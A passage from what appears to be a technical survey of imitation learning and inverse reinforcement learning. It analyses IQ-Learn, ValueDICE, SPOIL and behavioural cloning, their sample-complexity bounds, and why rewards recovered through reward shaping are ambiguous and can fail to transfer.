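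*RAPID*, the drone-navigation system, uses LS-IQ with its absorbing-state rule and clipped Q-values, but keeps ordinary Bellman targets instead of the fixed target for expert pairs.

*RIZE* replaces the fixed rewards of $1/c$ and $-1/c$ with two learned targets, one for expert samples and one for learner samples. Each target moves towards the average implied reward of its group. The method also trains its critic to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the mean.

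With moving targets, the reward no longer has a fixed bound. For a state-action pair that only the expert visits, the reward player maximises $r-c(r-\lambda_E)^2$, where $\lambda_E$ is the expert target, and the best reward is $\lambda_E+1/(2c)$. If the expert and learner share no pairs, the reward rises by another $1/(2c)$ each time the target catches up, without limit. In the paper's experiments with ten demonstrations, however, the rewards stabilised for robots such as HalfCheetah and Ant.

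In tests on four robots with three and ten demonstrations, *RIZE* outperformed LS-IQ and SQIL, and was the only method to reach the expert's level on Humanoid. IQ-Learn was the only competitive baseline, which conflicts with the ranking in the LS-IQ paper. Garg and colleagues reported near-expert scores for IQ-Learn on Humanoid with a single demonstration. These disagreements suggest that implementation and tuning matter about as much as the choice of repair. One of the main *RIZE* comparisons plots only the best quarter of episodes, so it is weak evidence about reliability.

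The table lists the conditions with what goes wrong without them and the available repairs.

| Condition | Symptom when it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| $\phi$ never decreases | $J^*$ is not concave, and a restricted model can settle on the wrong action | Use Jensen-Shannon or reverse KL, or flatten $\phi$ at its peak |
| The penalty does not depend on the policy | The softmax of $Q$ is no longer the best response | Add a critic for squared rewards to the policy step |
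| The expert visits every pair the learner can reach | Rewards and Q-values head towards minus infinity | Penalise rewards on the mixture, which keeps them within $\pm1/c$ |
| Averages over next states are exact | The penalty grows by $c\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}[V(s')]$ | Draw two next states, learn the average next value, or use a target network; deterministic tasks need no repair |
| Limits apply to the implied reward | A bounded or smooth $Q$ implies rewards outside the limit | Penalise violations by the implied reward on sampled transitions |
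| Absorbing states have their own value | The learner ends episodes early | Use $r_A/(1-\gamma)$ as the absorbing state's value |
| Time limits do not count as endings | The final transition gets an inflated reward | Keep the learned $V(s')$ at the cut-off |

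## What the objective can learn from expert data alone

Offline IQ-Learn uses the expert's state-action pairs and the state that followed each one, while behavioural cloning uses only the pairs. Without a reward penalty, the two methods have the same objective, so the next states matter less than one might expect.

### Cloning inside the objective

With no penalty, $\phi(x)=x$ and the objective is

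$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)].$$

The telescoping identity holds for the expert's occupancy measure, so the last term equals $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')]$. The next-state values cancel, which leaves

$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)\big].$$

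This is the log-likelihood that behavioural cloning maximises, with the softmax of $Q$ as the policy. Neither $\gamma$ nor the transition rule appears in it. In the one-state task with the 80/20 expert, the maximum is $-0.50$, reached when the policy matches the expert's probabilities.

The chi-squared penalty brings the dynamics back. Since $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, the penalised objective is

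$$J^*(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log\pi_Q]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[\big(\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

When Q is a full table, we can choose the policy and the state values independently, because adding the same number to every Q-value in a state changes $V$ but doesn't change the softmax policy. For each policy, the best $V$ minimizes the squared term. The values of the next states can offset part of the difference between two actions' log-probabilities if the actions lead to different states, but not if both lead to the same state.

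In the one-state task, changing $V$ shifts both rewards equally, so the best $V$ makes their average zero. The penalty is then $c$ times the variance of $\log\pi_Q$ under the expert. For $c=0.5$, the solution at 68% has a log-likelihood of $-0.536$ and a penalty of 0.045. Subtracting the penalty gives the value of $-0.58$ found earlier. The discount factor affects $V$ but not the policy.

For a deterministic expert, the penalty does not change the learned policy in recorded states. If the learner's probability of each expert action approaches 1 and every $V$ is zero, the log-likelihood and the penalty both approach zero, their best possible values. A tabular learner therefore learns the cloned policy on those states, whatever the dynamics, $\gamma$ or $c$. A neural network may behave differently, because the penalty also affects how it generalises across states.

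Garg and colleagues write their offline objective in this form. They note that it resembles regularised behavioural cloning and matches the objective of conservative Q-learning with all rewards set to zero. Conservative Q-learning is an offline reinforcement learning method that holds down the values of actions missing from the data.

Limiting the reward to an allowed set is also a penalty, with $\psi$ infinite outside the set. The objective is then still the log-likelihood, but the dynamics determine which policies the allowed rewards can produce. Conversely, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that cloning over any class of policies with bounded log-probabilities is equivalent to the min-max problem with the rewards $r=\log\pi$. For such a reward, the soft value of every state is zero, so the objective doesn't depend on the transitions.

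### When the sample breaks the flow constraint

The cancellation relies on the flow constraint, which a finite sample need not satisfy. Suppose we know the transition rule and the starting distribution exactly but estimate the expert's occupancy measure by $\hat\rho$. The unpenalised objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}\big[\log\pi_Q\big]+\sum_s V(s)\,b(s),$$

where

$$b(s)=\sum_a\hat\rho(s,a)-(1-\gamma)p_0(s)-\gamma\sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a}\hat\rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)P(s\mid\tilde s,\tilde a)$$

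is the amount by which the sample violates the constraint in state $s$.

Suppose an action leads from the starting state to state A or state B with equal probability, and the next action ends the episode. Two of three demonstrations reach A. With $\gamma=0.9$, the extra term is $0.015\,(V(A)-V(B))$. Raising every Q-value in A by the same amount leaves the policy unchanged but increases the objective without limit, so the objective has no maximum. A penalty keeps the values finite, but they still partly reflect chance, because the demonstrations happened to reach A more often and this looks like a preference for A.

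Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the corresponding correction for finite-horizon tasks. At each step, it is the value of the observed next state minus the expected value of the next state, $V(s')-\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$. This averages to zero over the expert's true behaviour but not over a finite sample. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the correction vanishes and the finite-sample problem is exactly maximum likelihood. With random transitions, one can still leave out the correction and fit the softmax policies by maximum likelihood, but that problem is generally not convex in the reward, whereas the min-max problem remains convex.

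Offline IQ-Learn avoids the difficulty by estimating the initial-state term from the same expert transitions, so the next-state values cancel within each sample. Without a penalty, its objective is then exactly that of behavioral cloning on any data set, even one with missing steps.

The online estimator takes half of its samples for that term from the learner's buffer $\mathcal{B}$. Without a penalty, its objective is

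$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}[\log\pi_Q]+\tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho}[V(s)-\gamma V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{B}}[V(s)-\gamma V(s')]\Big).$$

With exact occupancy measures, the two averages in the bracket are equal, so interaction with the environment adds nothing. They usually differ when the data is finite and the steps are weighted equally, and the bracket then tends to raise the values of states the expert visits more often than the learner.

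### The loop test and the discount-factor test

Garg and colleagues offer two experiments as evidence that IQ-Learn uses the dynamics. One is the three-state loop described earlier, where the only demonstration is missing one state. Cloning scored 54 on this task, while online IQ-Learn and SQIL both scored 100.

The winning methods, unlike cloning, could visit the missing state during training, so the comparison shows the value of interaction with the environment. It provides no evidence about offline IQ-Learn, which has no data on that state either.

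Interaction alone isn't enough, however. If the penalty covers only expert samples, the Q-values in the missing state enter the objective only through $V$, which is symmetric in the actions. In a table, Q-values that start equal there stay equal, so the learner never learns which action leads back. Penalising rewards on the learner's own transitions fixes this by pulling the returning action's Q-value towards $\gamma$ times the value of the expert's state, and the other actions' Q-values towards $\gamma$ times the lower value of the missing state. SQIL's Bellman errors on learner samples have the same effect. A perfect score for IQ-Learn therefore suggests that its penalty covered learner samples, or that a network happened to generalise correctly.

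The other experiment sets $\gamma$ to zero in offline CartPole with one demonstration. Training became unstable and returns fell sharply, whereas it was stable with $\gamma=0.99$. Garg and colleagues conclude that the dynamics help. Since $\gamma$ cancels from the log-likelihood, it can only have affected training through the penalty. At $\gamma=0$ the penalty is $c\,Q(s,a)^2$, which keeps the Q-values of expert actions near zero. At $\gamma=0.99$ it keeps each one near the discounted value of the next state. The result shows that the second penalty regularised this network better. It is weaker evidence that the network learned anything about the consequences of actions, and it comes from a single task.

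### ValueDICE without the environment

Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, ask whether ValueDICE's offline advantage over cloning comes from matching occupancy measures. They start from a lower bound that applies to every offline algorithm. For any such algorithm there is a task with a deterministic expert on which, given $m$ expert state-action pairs, the loss of return is at least of order

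$$\min\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{|S|}{(1-\gamma)^2m}\Big).$$

With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the second term falls below the first only when $m$ exceeds 10,000. Cloning achieves this bound up to logarithmic factors, so no offline method can do much better in the worst case. Another method could still beat cloning on particular tasks.

For $\gamma=0$ and finite sets of states and actions, Li and colleagues prove that the cloned policy is one of the optimal solutions of ValueDICE's offline game. If the learner gives any probability to an action that never appears in the data for a recorded state, the opposing player can make the learner's objective arbitrarily bad by choosing an extreme enough value for that action in that state. The optimum is not unique, because the game does not constrain the policy in unrecorded states. Li and colleagues expect the same result for $\gamma>0$ but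 describe a proof as technically difficult.

A simpler distance is the sum over time steps of the absolute differences between the learner's occupancies and the recorded ones. A theorem for this distance states that the cloned policy is the only optimum, assuming a finite horizon, one demonstration from a deterministic expert, and a learner that acts uniformly at random in unrecorded states.

The proof works backwards from the last step. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner is in the recorded state at that step, and $p$ the probability that it takes the recorded action there. The differences at this step sum to $2(1-xp)$, which is smallest at $p=1$. With deterministic transitions, the argument extends to earlier steps, because copying each recorded action leads to the next recorded state.

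With random transitions, the theorem needs a further condition. Suppose the expert's first action reaches the recorded second state only 10% of the time, while another action always reaches it, and a learner that misses it cannot return to the recorded path. In a three-step task, copying the expert gives differences of 0, 1.8 and 1.8, for a total of 3.6. Taking the other action first gives 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 2, so the cloned policy is not optimal. The published proof has a gap here because it compares the effect of the action choice with the difference at one later step instead of the sum over all later steps. The gap does not affect the explanation of the robot experiments, where transitions are almost deterministic. Li and colleagues conjecture that other adversarial methods also reduce to cloning offline.

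Their experiments support this explanation. They used one complete demonstration per MuJoCo robot and five seeds. Cloning did well early in training and then deteriorated, which is a sign of overfitting. Adding a small penalty on the size of the network's weights (weight decay) made it perform as well as ValueDICE. ValueDICE already had a regulariser, borrowed from image generation, and did poorly without it, but it could still outperform unregularised cloning with $\gamma$ set to zero. As ValueDICE trained, it also reduced the squared error on the demonstrations, which is the loss that cloning minimises.

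The baseline also affected the original comparison. Its cloned policy learned both the mean and the spread of each action through shared hidden layers. Li and colleagues found that this made cloning perform much worse, and trained their own version to predict a single action.

One demonstration was enough because a complete recording of a nearly deterministic task leaves few opportunities for errors to compound. For such tasks, the bound on behavioral cloning's loss with $n$ demonstrations of length $T$ is of order $|S|T/n$, whereas the general bound is of order $|S|T^2/n$. Keeping only some steps of each recording removes this advantage, because the learner then has no data for some of the states it must pass through.

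When given ten demonstrations with only every 20th step kept, ValueDICE failed even when it could interact with the environment, while Discriminator-Actor-Critic still worked. Because both methods match occupancy measures, Li and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation, and they suspect that ValueDICE struggles because it lacks a target network. Adding a target network to ValueDICE would have tested this more directly.

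IQ-Learn outperformed cloning in the offline tests. But if the expert takes one action in each state and the Q-function is stored as a full table, the penalised objective has the same solution as cloning on the recorded states. IQ-Learn's advantage in those tests therefore probably came from the way its penalty regularised the network. Comparing it with well-regularised cloning would show how much of the advantage remains.

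### Why the best Q may not contain a policy

The identity with cloning depends on the entropy bonus. With an entropy weight of $\beta$, the unpenalised objective is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\log\pi_Q]$, so the differences between policies' objective values shrink in proportion to $\beta$. In the one-state task with $\beta=1$, equal Q-values for both actions give an objective of $-0.69$, and the expert's policy gives $-0.50$. With $\beta=0.01$, the gap is 0.0019.

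At $\beta=0$ the gap disappears, and the objective is the dual function that Moulin and colleagues criticise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\max_{a'}Q(s,a')\Big].$$

With expert data alone, the objective is never positive, and it equals zero for any $Q$ that gives all actions in a state the same value. Such a $Q$ is therefore optimal even though it contains no information about which action to take. For a deterministic expert, informative Q-functions are also optimal, but they score no higher than the uninformative ones.

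Moulin and colleagues therefore solve the policy player's side of the problem, using the comparison of the expert's and the learner's actions introduced earlier:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)Q(s,a')\Big].$$

The reason for using it is the performance-difference lemma. Let $Q^\pi$ and $V^\pi$ be the learner's ordinary value functions for the true reward. Averaging the Bellman equation over the expert's occupancy measure and applying the telescoping identity gives

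$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[V^\pi(s_0)\big].$$

The last term is the learner's normalised return $\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r]$, so the learner's loss is exactly $\mathcal{L}(\pi,Q^\pi)$. Since $Q^\pi$ is unknown, the learner uses the upper bound from a class $\mathcal{Q}$ that contains $Q^\pi$.

In each round of SPOIL, the critic chooses the $Q_k$ that maximises $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_k,Q)$, the sample estimate of $\mathcal{L}$. The actor then updates the policy with the exponential-weights rule described earlier, using step size $\eta$. After $K$ rounds, the algorithm returns one of its policies at random. When the Q-functions are linear in known features, the critic only needs the difference between the expert's average features and the learner's in the recorded states. Its best response points in the direction of that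 difference, at the largest allowed size.

To bound the loss, let $\Delta_k$ be the largest error of $\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_k,Q)$ over the class. Then

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k})\le\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_k,Q^{\pi_k})+\Delta_k\le\hat{\mathcal{L}}(\pi_k,Q_k)+\Delta_k\le\mathcal{L}(\pi_k,Q_k)+2\Delta_k.$$

The middle step holds because $Q_k$ is the critic's best response and $Q^{\pi_k}$ belongs to the class. Averaging over rounds leaves two quantities to control. The average of $\mathcal{L}(\pi_k,Q_k)$ is the actor's regret, meaning how much better it would have done against these critics by playing the expert's policy throughout. For exponential weights, the regret is at most

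$$\frac{\log|A|}{\eta K}+\frac{\eta}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

which falls as $1/\sqrt K$ for the best step size. The average of $\Delta_k$ falls as the number of demonstrations grows.

With linear Q-functions in $d$ features, SPOIL comes within a constant multiple of $\epsilon$ of the expert's normalised return using about

$$\frac{d}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}$$

expert samples, up to logarithmic factors. The fourth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$ given earlier applies to the ordinary discounted return, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large. The $1/\epsilon^4$ dependence for general classes arises because the actor's policy depends on the sum of all past critics. A sum of linear functions is still linear, but a sum of general functions becomes more complex with every round, and the number of rounds itself grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. With ten actions, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the theorem calls for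 about 4.6 million rounds.

$\mathcal{Q}$ must contain the Q-function of every policy, even those the algorithm never tries. If the class is off by a small amount everywhere, the guarantee weakens by a similar amount. Moulin and colleagues would like to require accuracy only near the expert's data or only for certain policies, but they are not optimistic about proving such a result. However, the theorem assumes nothing about the expert, whose choices may even depend on the past.

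Moulin and colleagues compared SPOIL with cloning in a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and seven features. One expert was a softmax of a linear function, and the other was a neural network trained to resemble it. Over ten seeds, SPOIL imitated both well, while cloning did much worse on the neural network expert even though its policy class contained that expert. The cloned network gave the recorded actions a probability of almost 1. Moulin and colleagues cite this to rule out poor optimisation, but it also suggests memorisation, and the results of Li and colleagues are a reason to repeat the test with regularisation.

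Another of their examples shows that a policy can match the expert's return without matching its behaviour. A single state has five actions with feature values $-2,-1,0,1,2$, and the reward is proportional to the feature. The expert takes each of the two extreme actions 47% of the time. A policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the feature must favour one end or be uniform, so it cannot resemble the expert. Moulin and colleagues use this example to show that existing bounds for cloning with the wrong policy class can be poor. The clone still earns the same return as the expert, because maximum likelihood picks the uniform policy and the average feature is zero under both policies.

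A neural version of SPOIL did about as well as IQ-Learn and better than behavioural cloning on CartPole, Acrobot and the lunar lander, with demonstrations taken from the IQ-Learn code. This version replaced the analysed algorithm's best response for the critic with a single gradient step, and its exponential weights with a soft Q-learning update. The comparison used the best policy each method found during training, so it doesn't show whether performance later got worse.

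### Reward tests and Q-function tests

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) had already optimised $\mathcal{L}$ with the AdVIL algorithm, which updates the policy and the critic by simultaneous gradient steps. Because $\mathcal{L}$ is linear in the critic, AdVIL avoids ValueDICE's average of an exponential, which is hard to estimate from few samples. SPOIL's guarantee does not apply to AdVIL, because the proof holds only if the critic plays a best response.

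Swamy and colleagues use the same framework to compare families of algorithms. For tasks of $T$ steps with rewards between $-1$ and 1, they ask how far the learner's total return can fall below the expert's when the best test in a given class still separates the learner from the expert by $\epsilon$ per step.

| What the test compares | Data needed | Largest loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along the learner's and the expert's own trajectories | Interaction | Order $\epsilon T$ |
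| Q-values of the learner's and the expert's actions, in the expert's states | Demonstrations only | Order $\epsilon T^2$ |
| Q-values of the learner's and the expert's actions, in the learner's states | Interaction and an expert who answers queries | Order $\epsilon HT$ |

Here $H$ bounds how much return the expert could lose through one arbitrary mistake before recovering. Swamy and colleagues place GAIL and SQIL in the first row, cloning and ValueDICE in the second, and DAgger in the third. They construct examples showing that the growth in the first two rows is unavoidable.

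The difference appears in a task where one wrong move at the start sends the learner over a cliff permanently. If $T=100$, a learner that makes this mistake 10% of the time loses about 10 units of return. A reward test can penalise the learner at every step it spends at the bottom, which gives an average difference of about 0.1. A test in the expert's states detects only the first wrong action, so the average difference over 100 steps is about 0.001 when the Q-function is scaled to the same range as a reward. Multiplying 0.1 by $T$ and 0.001 by $T^2$ gives the same loss of 10.

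The quadratic factor thus comes from the scaling. If $Q$ is the learner's Q-function for the reward $r$, the performance-difference lemma makes the two comparisons equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]-\mathbb{E}_\rho[r]=\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[Q(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

This is why ValueDICE and IQ-Learn can replace the reward with a Q-function. But a reward of size 1 can produce Q-values of size $T$, so the same absolute accuracy gives a much weaker guarantee when it is measured on rescaled Q-values.

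The framework also takes $\epsilon$ as given and doesn't address how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Li and colleagues object that the framework's comparison of cloning with ValueDICE mainly concerns unlimited data. Moulin and colleagues make a similar point about AdVIL, whose analysis shows the same error growth as cloning but not which method reaches a small error sooner.

### How many demonstrations

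For cloning, the most favourable results come from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They assume that the expert belongs to a known class $\Pi$ of policies and that cloning maximises the log-likelihood. For a finite class and a stochastic expert, the number of demonstrations needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total return over $T$ steps is of order

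$$\frac{T^2\log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The total return can be as large as $T$, so an error of $\epsilon$ is a fraction $\epsilon/T$ of the maximum. For a fixed fraction, the number of demonstrations needed does not depend on the horizon unless the class grows with it. For a deterministic expert, the dependence on accuracy improves to $1/\epsilon$.

This is compatible with the $T^2\epsilon$ bound of Ross and Bagnell because the two results measure error differently. Ross and Bagnell start from the rate of mistakes per step. Bounding the chance of a mistake anywhere in a trajectory multiplies that rate by $T$, and bounding the return lost after a mistake multiplies it by $T$ again. Foster and colleagues avoid the first factor because log-likelihood adds up over a whole trajectory, which lets them bound the mismatch between whole trajectories directly.

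Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtain a comparable result for entropy-regularised inverse reinforcement learning with no reward penalty. They assume the environment is known, so the learner can compute the optimal return for any candidate reward and needs demonstrations only to estimate the expert's average reward. They also assume that rewards are linear in $d$ known, bounded features, and that every change in the weights affects behaviour.

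Once the number of demonstrations $n$ is large enough, the KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learner's is at most a constant times the smallest divergence any reward in the class can achieve, plus a term of order $1/n$. Earlier bounds for this kind of problem shrank only as $1/\sqrt n$. When transitions are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the leading term is about $d/(2n)$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and 100 demonstrations, that is 0.05.

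In that favourable case, they also prove that no method can estimate the reward weights at a faster rate. With random transitions, the leading term can be larger because of the value correction described above. Maximum likelihood over rewards might do better there, but its objective is generally not convex. It is an open question whether any algorithm can be both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

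The table sets the assumptions side by side. For the first three rows, $\epsilon$ is the allowed loss of total return.

| Method | What must be simple | Access to the environment | Demonstrations or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning (Foster and colleagues) | The expert's policy | None | $T^2\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\epsilon^2$ |
| SPOIL, linear (Moulin and colleagues) | The Q-functions of all policies | None | $d/\big((1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\big)$ |
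| SPOIL, general (Moulin and colleagues) | The Q-functions of all policies | None | Grows as $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Min-max problem (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | The reward | Known transitions | KL term of order $1/n$ |

Cloning with a log-linear policy in $d$ features also reaches a rate of $d/n$, so knowing the environment does not always improve the rate. It helps when a few features can describe the reward but not the policy, as with a driver who has simple preferences but a complicated way of satisfying them. If the true reward belongs to the class, the learner can also match the expert's return without reproducing its trajectories, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour identify settings where this gives inverse reinforcement learning an advantage over cloning.

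## Whether the implicit reward can be used as a reward

Every Q-function defines a reward, $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$, for which the softmax policy of $Q$ is optimal. This implicit reward may not be the expert's own, and an agent trained on it may not behave well after the environment changes. Garg and colleagues report high correlations between implicit and true rewards, but they warn that the implicit reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so it cannot simply be reused in another environment.

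### Many rewards, one policy

Take any Q-function and add a number $b(s)$ to the Q-value of every action in state $s$. The softmax policy stays the same, because the factor $e^{b(s)}$ appears in both its numerator and its denominator. The soft value $V(s)$ also rises by $b(s)$, so the implicit reward becomes

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+b(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[b(s')].$$

Over $T$ steps, the extra terms add up to $b(s_0)-\gamma^T b(s_T)$. The agent cannot influence the starting state, and the second term vanishes in a task that never ends. Kang identifies this change as potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Designers use it to add hints to a reward without changing which policy is optimal. In tasks that end, $b$ must be zero in the absorbing states. Otherwise the term $-\gamma^T b(s_T)$ rewards the agent for choosing one ending over another.

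Shaping accounts for all the ambiguity. Suppose two rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ lead to the same softmax policy $\pi$. Then

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q_1(s,a)-V_1(s)=Q_2(s,a)-V_2(s),$$

so $Q_1-Q_2=V_1-V_2$, which depends only on the state. Call this difference $b(s)$. Subtracting one soft Bellman equation from the other gives $r_1-r_2=b(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b(s')]$. Kang credits the result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who proved it for the econometric version of the model, and to Cao and colleagues (2021), who stated it for entropy-regularised agents.

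With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, a reward consists of $|S||A|$ numbers. The expert's policy determines only $|S|(|A|-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. One number per state remains undetermined, however many demonstrations we collect in the same environment. This count holds when $\gamma$ and the entropy weight are known. If the entropy weight is unknown, the scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because doubling both the reward and the entropy weight leaves the policy unchanged.

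Choosing $b=-V$ makes every soft value zero and turns the reward into $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Any model that outputs action probabilities, such as a cloned policy or a language model, therefore also defines a reward for which it is optimal. Being able to compute a reward from a Q-function is weak evidence that the reward is the right one.

### What the penalty selects

Without a penalty, IQ-Learn's objective has the same value for every choice of $b$. Kang concludes that only the penalty selects a reward from the family, and that this selection is a preference and does not identify the true reward.

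For the chi-squared penalty, we can find the selected reward by shifting $Q$ by a small multiple of $b$ and setting the derivative of the objective to zero. The unpenalised part does not change, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\Big[r_Q(s,a)\big(b(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[b(s')]\big)\Big]=0\quad\text{for every } b.$$

This condition means that, of all the rewards that lead to the learned policy, IQ-Learn selects the one with the smallest average square on the expert's data.

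The selected reward equals $\frac{1}{2c}(1-\rho/\rho_E)$, as derived earlier, so it measures how far the learner's occupancy differs from the expert's. Its average over the expert's data is always zero, because $\rho$ and $\rho_E$ both sum to one. This holds whether the expert's true reward is 10 per step or 1.

The reward does not shrink to zero as the learner improves, because a smaller $c$ magnifies the remaining mismatch. In the one-state task with the 80/20 expert, the two rewards approach 0.28 and $-1.11$ as $c$ tends to zero. They differ by $\log 4$, which is the difference that makes an 80/20 split optimal.

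### A transfer failure

A task with two states shows what can go wrong. In state A, the agent can press a button, which earns a reward of 1 and moves it to state B, or wait, which earns nothing and leaves it in A. In B, it can only return to A, for no reward. With $\gamma=0.9$ and an entropy weight of 1, the soft values are 8.28 in A and 7.46 in B, and the expert in A presses the button 56% of the time.

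Now let $b(A)=0$ and $b(B)=10$. Pressing the button has a shifted reward of $1+0-0.9\times10=-8$, and returning to A has a shifted reward of 10. The agent still presses 56% of the time, because the 10 it collects one step later is worth 9 after discounting, which makes up for the loss.

Suppose the door to B then jams. Pressing the button still earns 1, but the agent stays in A. Under the true reward, it should now press 73% of the time. Under the shifted reward, pressing earns −8 and no later reward makes up for it, so the agent presses only 0.03% of the time.

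The table compares four rewards that all lead to the expert's policy while the door works. Each correlation compares a reward with the true reward across steps, weighted by how often the expert takes each step.

| Reward | Press | Wait | Return | Correlation with true reward | Presses after the door jams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 73% |
| Shifted by $b(B)=10$ | $-8$ | 0 | 10 | $-0.85$ | 0.03% |
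| Smallest average square | 0.15 | $-0.37$ | 0.15 | 0.49 | 63% |
| $\log\pi_E$ | $-0.57$ | $-0.83$ | 0 | $-0.27$ | 56% |

The reward recovered by IQ-Learn with the chi-squared penalty approaches the one with the smallest average square as $c$ tends to zero. It works much better here than the arbitrary shift because the agent still prefers the button, but it undervalues the button.

With $\log\pi_E$ as the reward, the agent keeps the expert's old policy after the door jams. The same happens under any transitions, because this reward makes the soft value of every state zero.

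The way Garg and colleagues compute their reward has the same property. For each observed transition they use $Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$. Since $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)$, this equals

$$r(s,a,s')=\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma V(s').$$

The last two terms are shaping terms, and they telescope under any dynamics. An agent trained on this reward after the door jams therefore relearns the old policy and presses 56% of the time. Getting a different policy requires computing $r(s,a)$ under the old dynamics and keeping it fixed, and then the choice of $b$ matters.

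Reusing the implicit reward is safer when the states are new but actions still have the same effects. This was the case in the chip-placement study, where IQ-Learn's reward outperformed the preference-trained one on an unseen design.

### What the correlations measure

Garg and colleagues report these Pearson correlations between the implicit reward and the environment's reward:

| Task | Correlation |
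|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| Lunar lander | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

The Hopper comparison used ten demonstrations and correlated total episode rewards. It also included GAIL, which reached a correlation of 0.90, and SQIL, which reached 0.72.

Comparing episode totals is a weak test because shaping largely cancels within an episode. In the two-state task, any episode that starts and ends in A has the same discounted total under the shifted reward as under the true one. The totals would correlate perfectly across such episodes, even though the step-by-step correlation is $-0.85$ and the shifted reward fails when the door jams.

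Episode length can also inflate the correlation. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so any constant positive reward would produce totals that correlate perfectly with the true ones. A step-by-step correlation cannot be computed for CartPole because the true reward never varies. Hopper's reward includes a bonus for each step the robot remains upright, which may also explain GAIL's high correlation there, since GAIL's rewards are always positive. HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length, so its correlation of 0.86 is probably better evidence than Hopper's 0.99.

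In a small grid world, Garg and colleagues found that IQ-Learn recovered rewards very similar to those of classical maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, and did so more than three times as fast. The similarity supports their implementation, but it is weaker evidence that the rewards are correct, because the classical method infers rewards from the same behaviour and is subject to the same ambiguity.

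Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test, comparing recovered and true rewards on individual state-action pairs. Across six maze and robot tasks, IQ-Learn averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.53 and a rank correlation of 0.64, both the second lowest of the nine methods. Its Pearson correlation ranged from 0.34 on a simulated kitchen to 0.65 on the largest maze. The best method, which Chen and colleagues designed, averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.77 and a rank correlation of 0.85.

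A reward can still be useful when its step-by-step correlation is low. The shifted reward in the two-state task has a strongly negative correlation, but it leads to the right behaviour as long as the door works.

Another test is to train a new agent from scratch on the recovered reward and measure how well it performs the task. A new agent makes mistakes the expert never made, so this test exposes errors in the reward far from the demonstrations, which correlations computed on good episodes can miss. But every reward in the shaping family passes if the agent trains in the original environment, so the dynamics must change before retraining can distinguish between these rewards.

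The documentation of econirl, a software package for estimating rewards from behaviour, reports that IQ-Learn's rewards, values and Q-functions failed the package's recovery checks in every setting tested. It recommends IQ-Learn for imitation, and other estimators for predicting how people would behave under changed conditions.

### Anchor actions

Recovering the true reward requires additional information that fixes $b(s)$ in each state. Econometricians usually assume that in every state they know the reward of one action, which Kang calls the anchor action. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, because the cost of a new engine is known.

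Let $a_s$ be the anchor action in state $s$ and $r_A(s)$ its known reward. The softmax formula gives $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi_E(a_s\mid s)$, and the soft Bellman equation gives $Q(s,a_s)=r_A(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a_s]$. Combining them,

$$V(s)=r_A(s)-\log\pi_E(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s,a_s\big].$$

This is an ordinary Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action, and it has exactly one bounded solution. Once we know $V$, we can compute $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ for every action, and then the reward.

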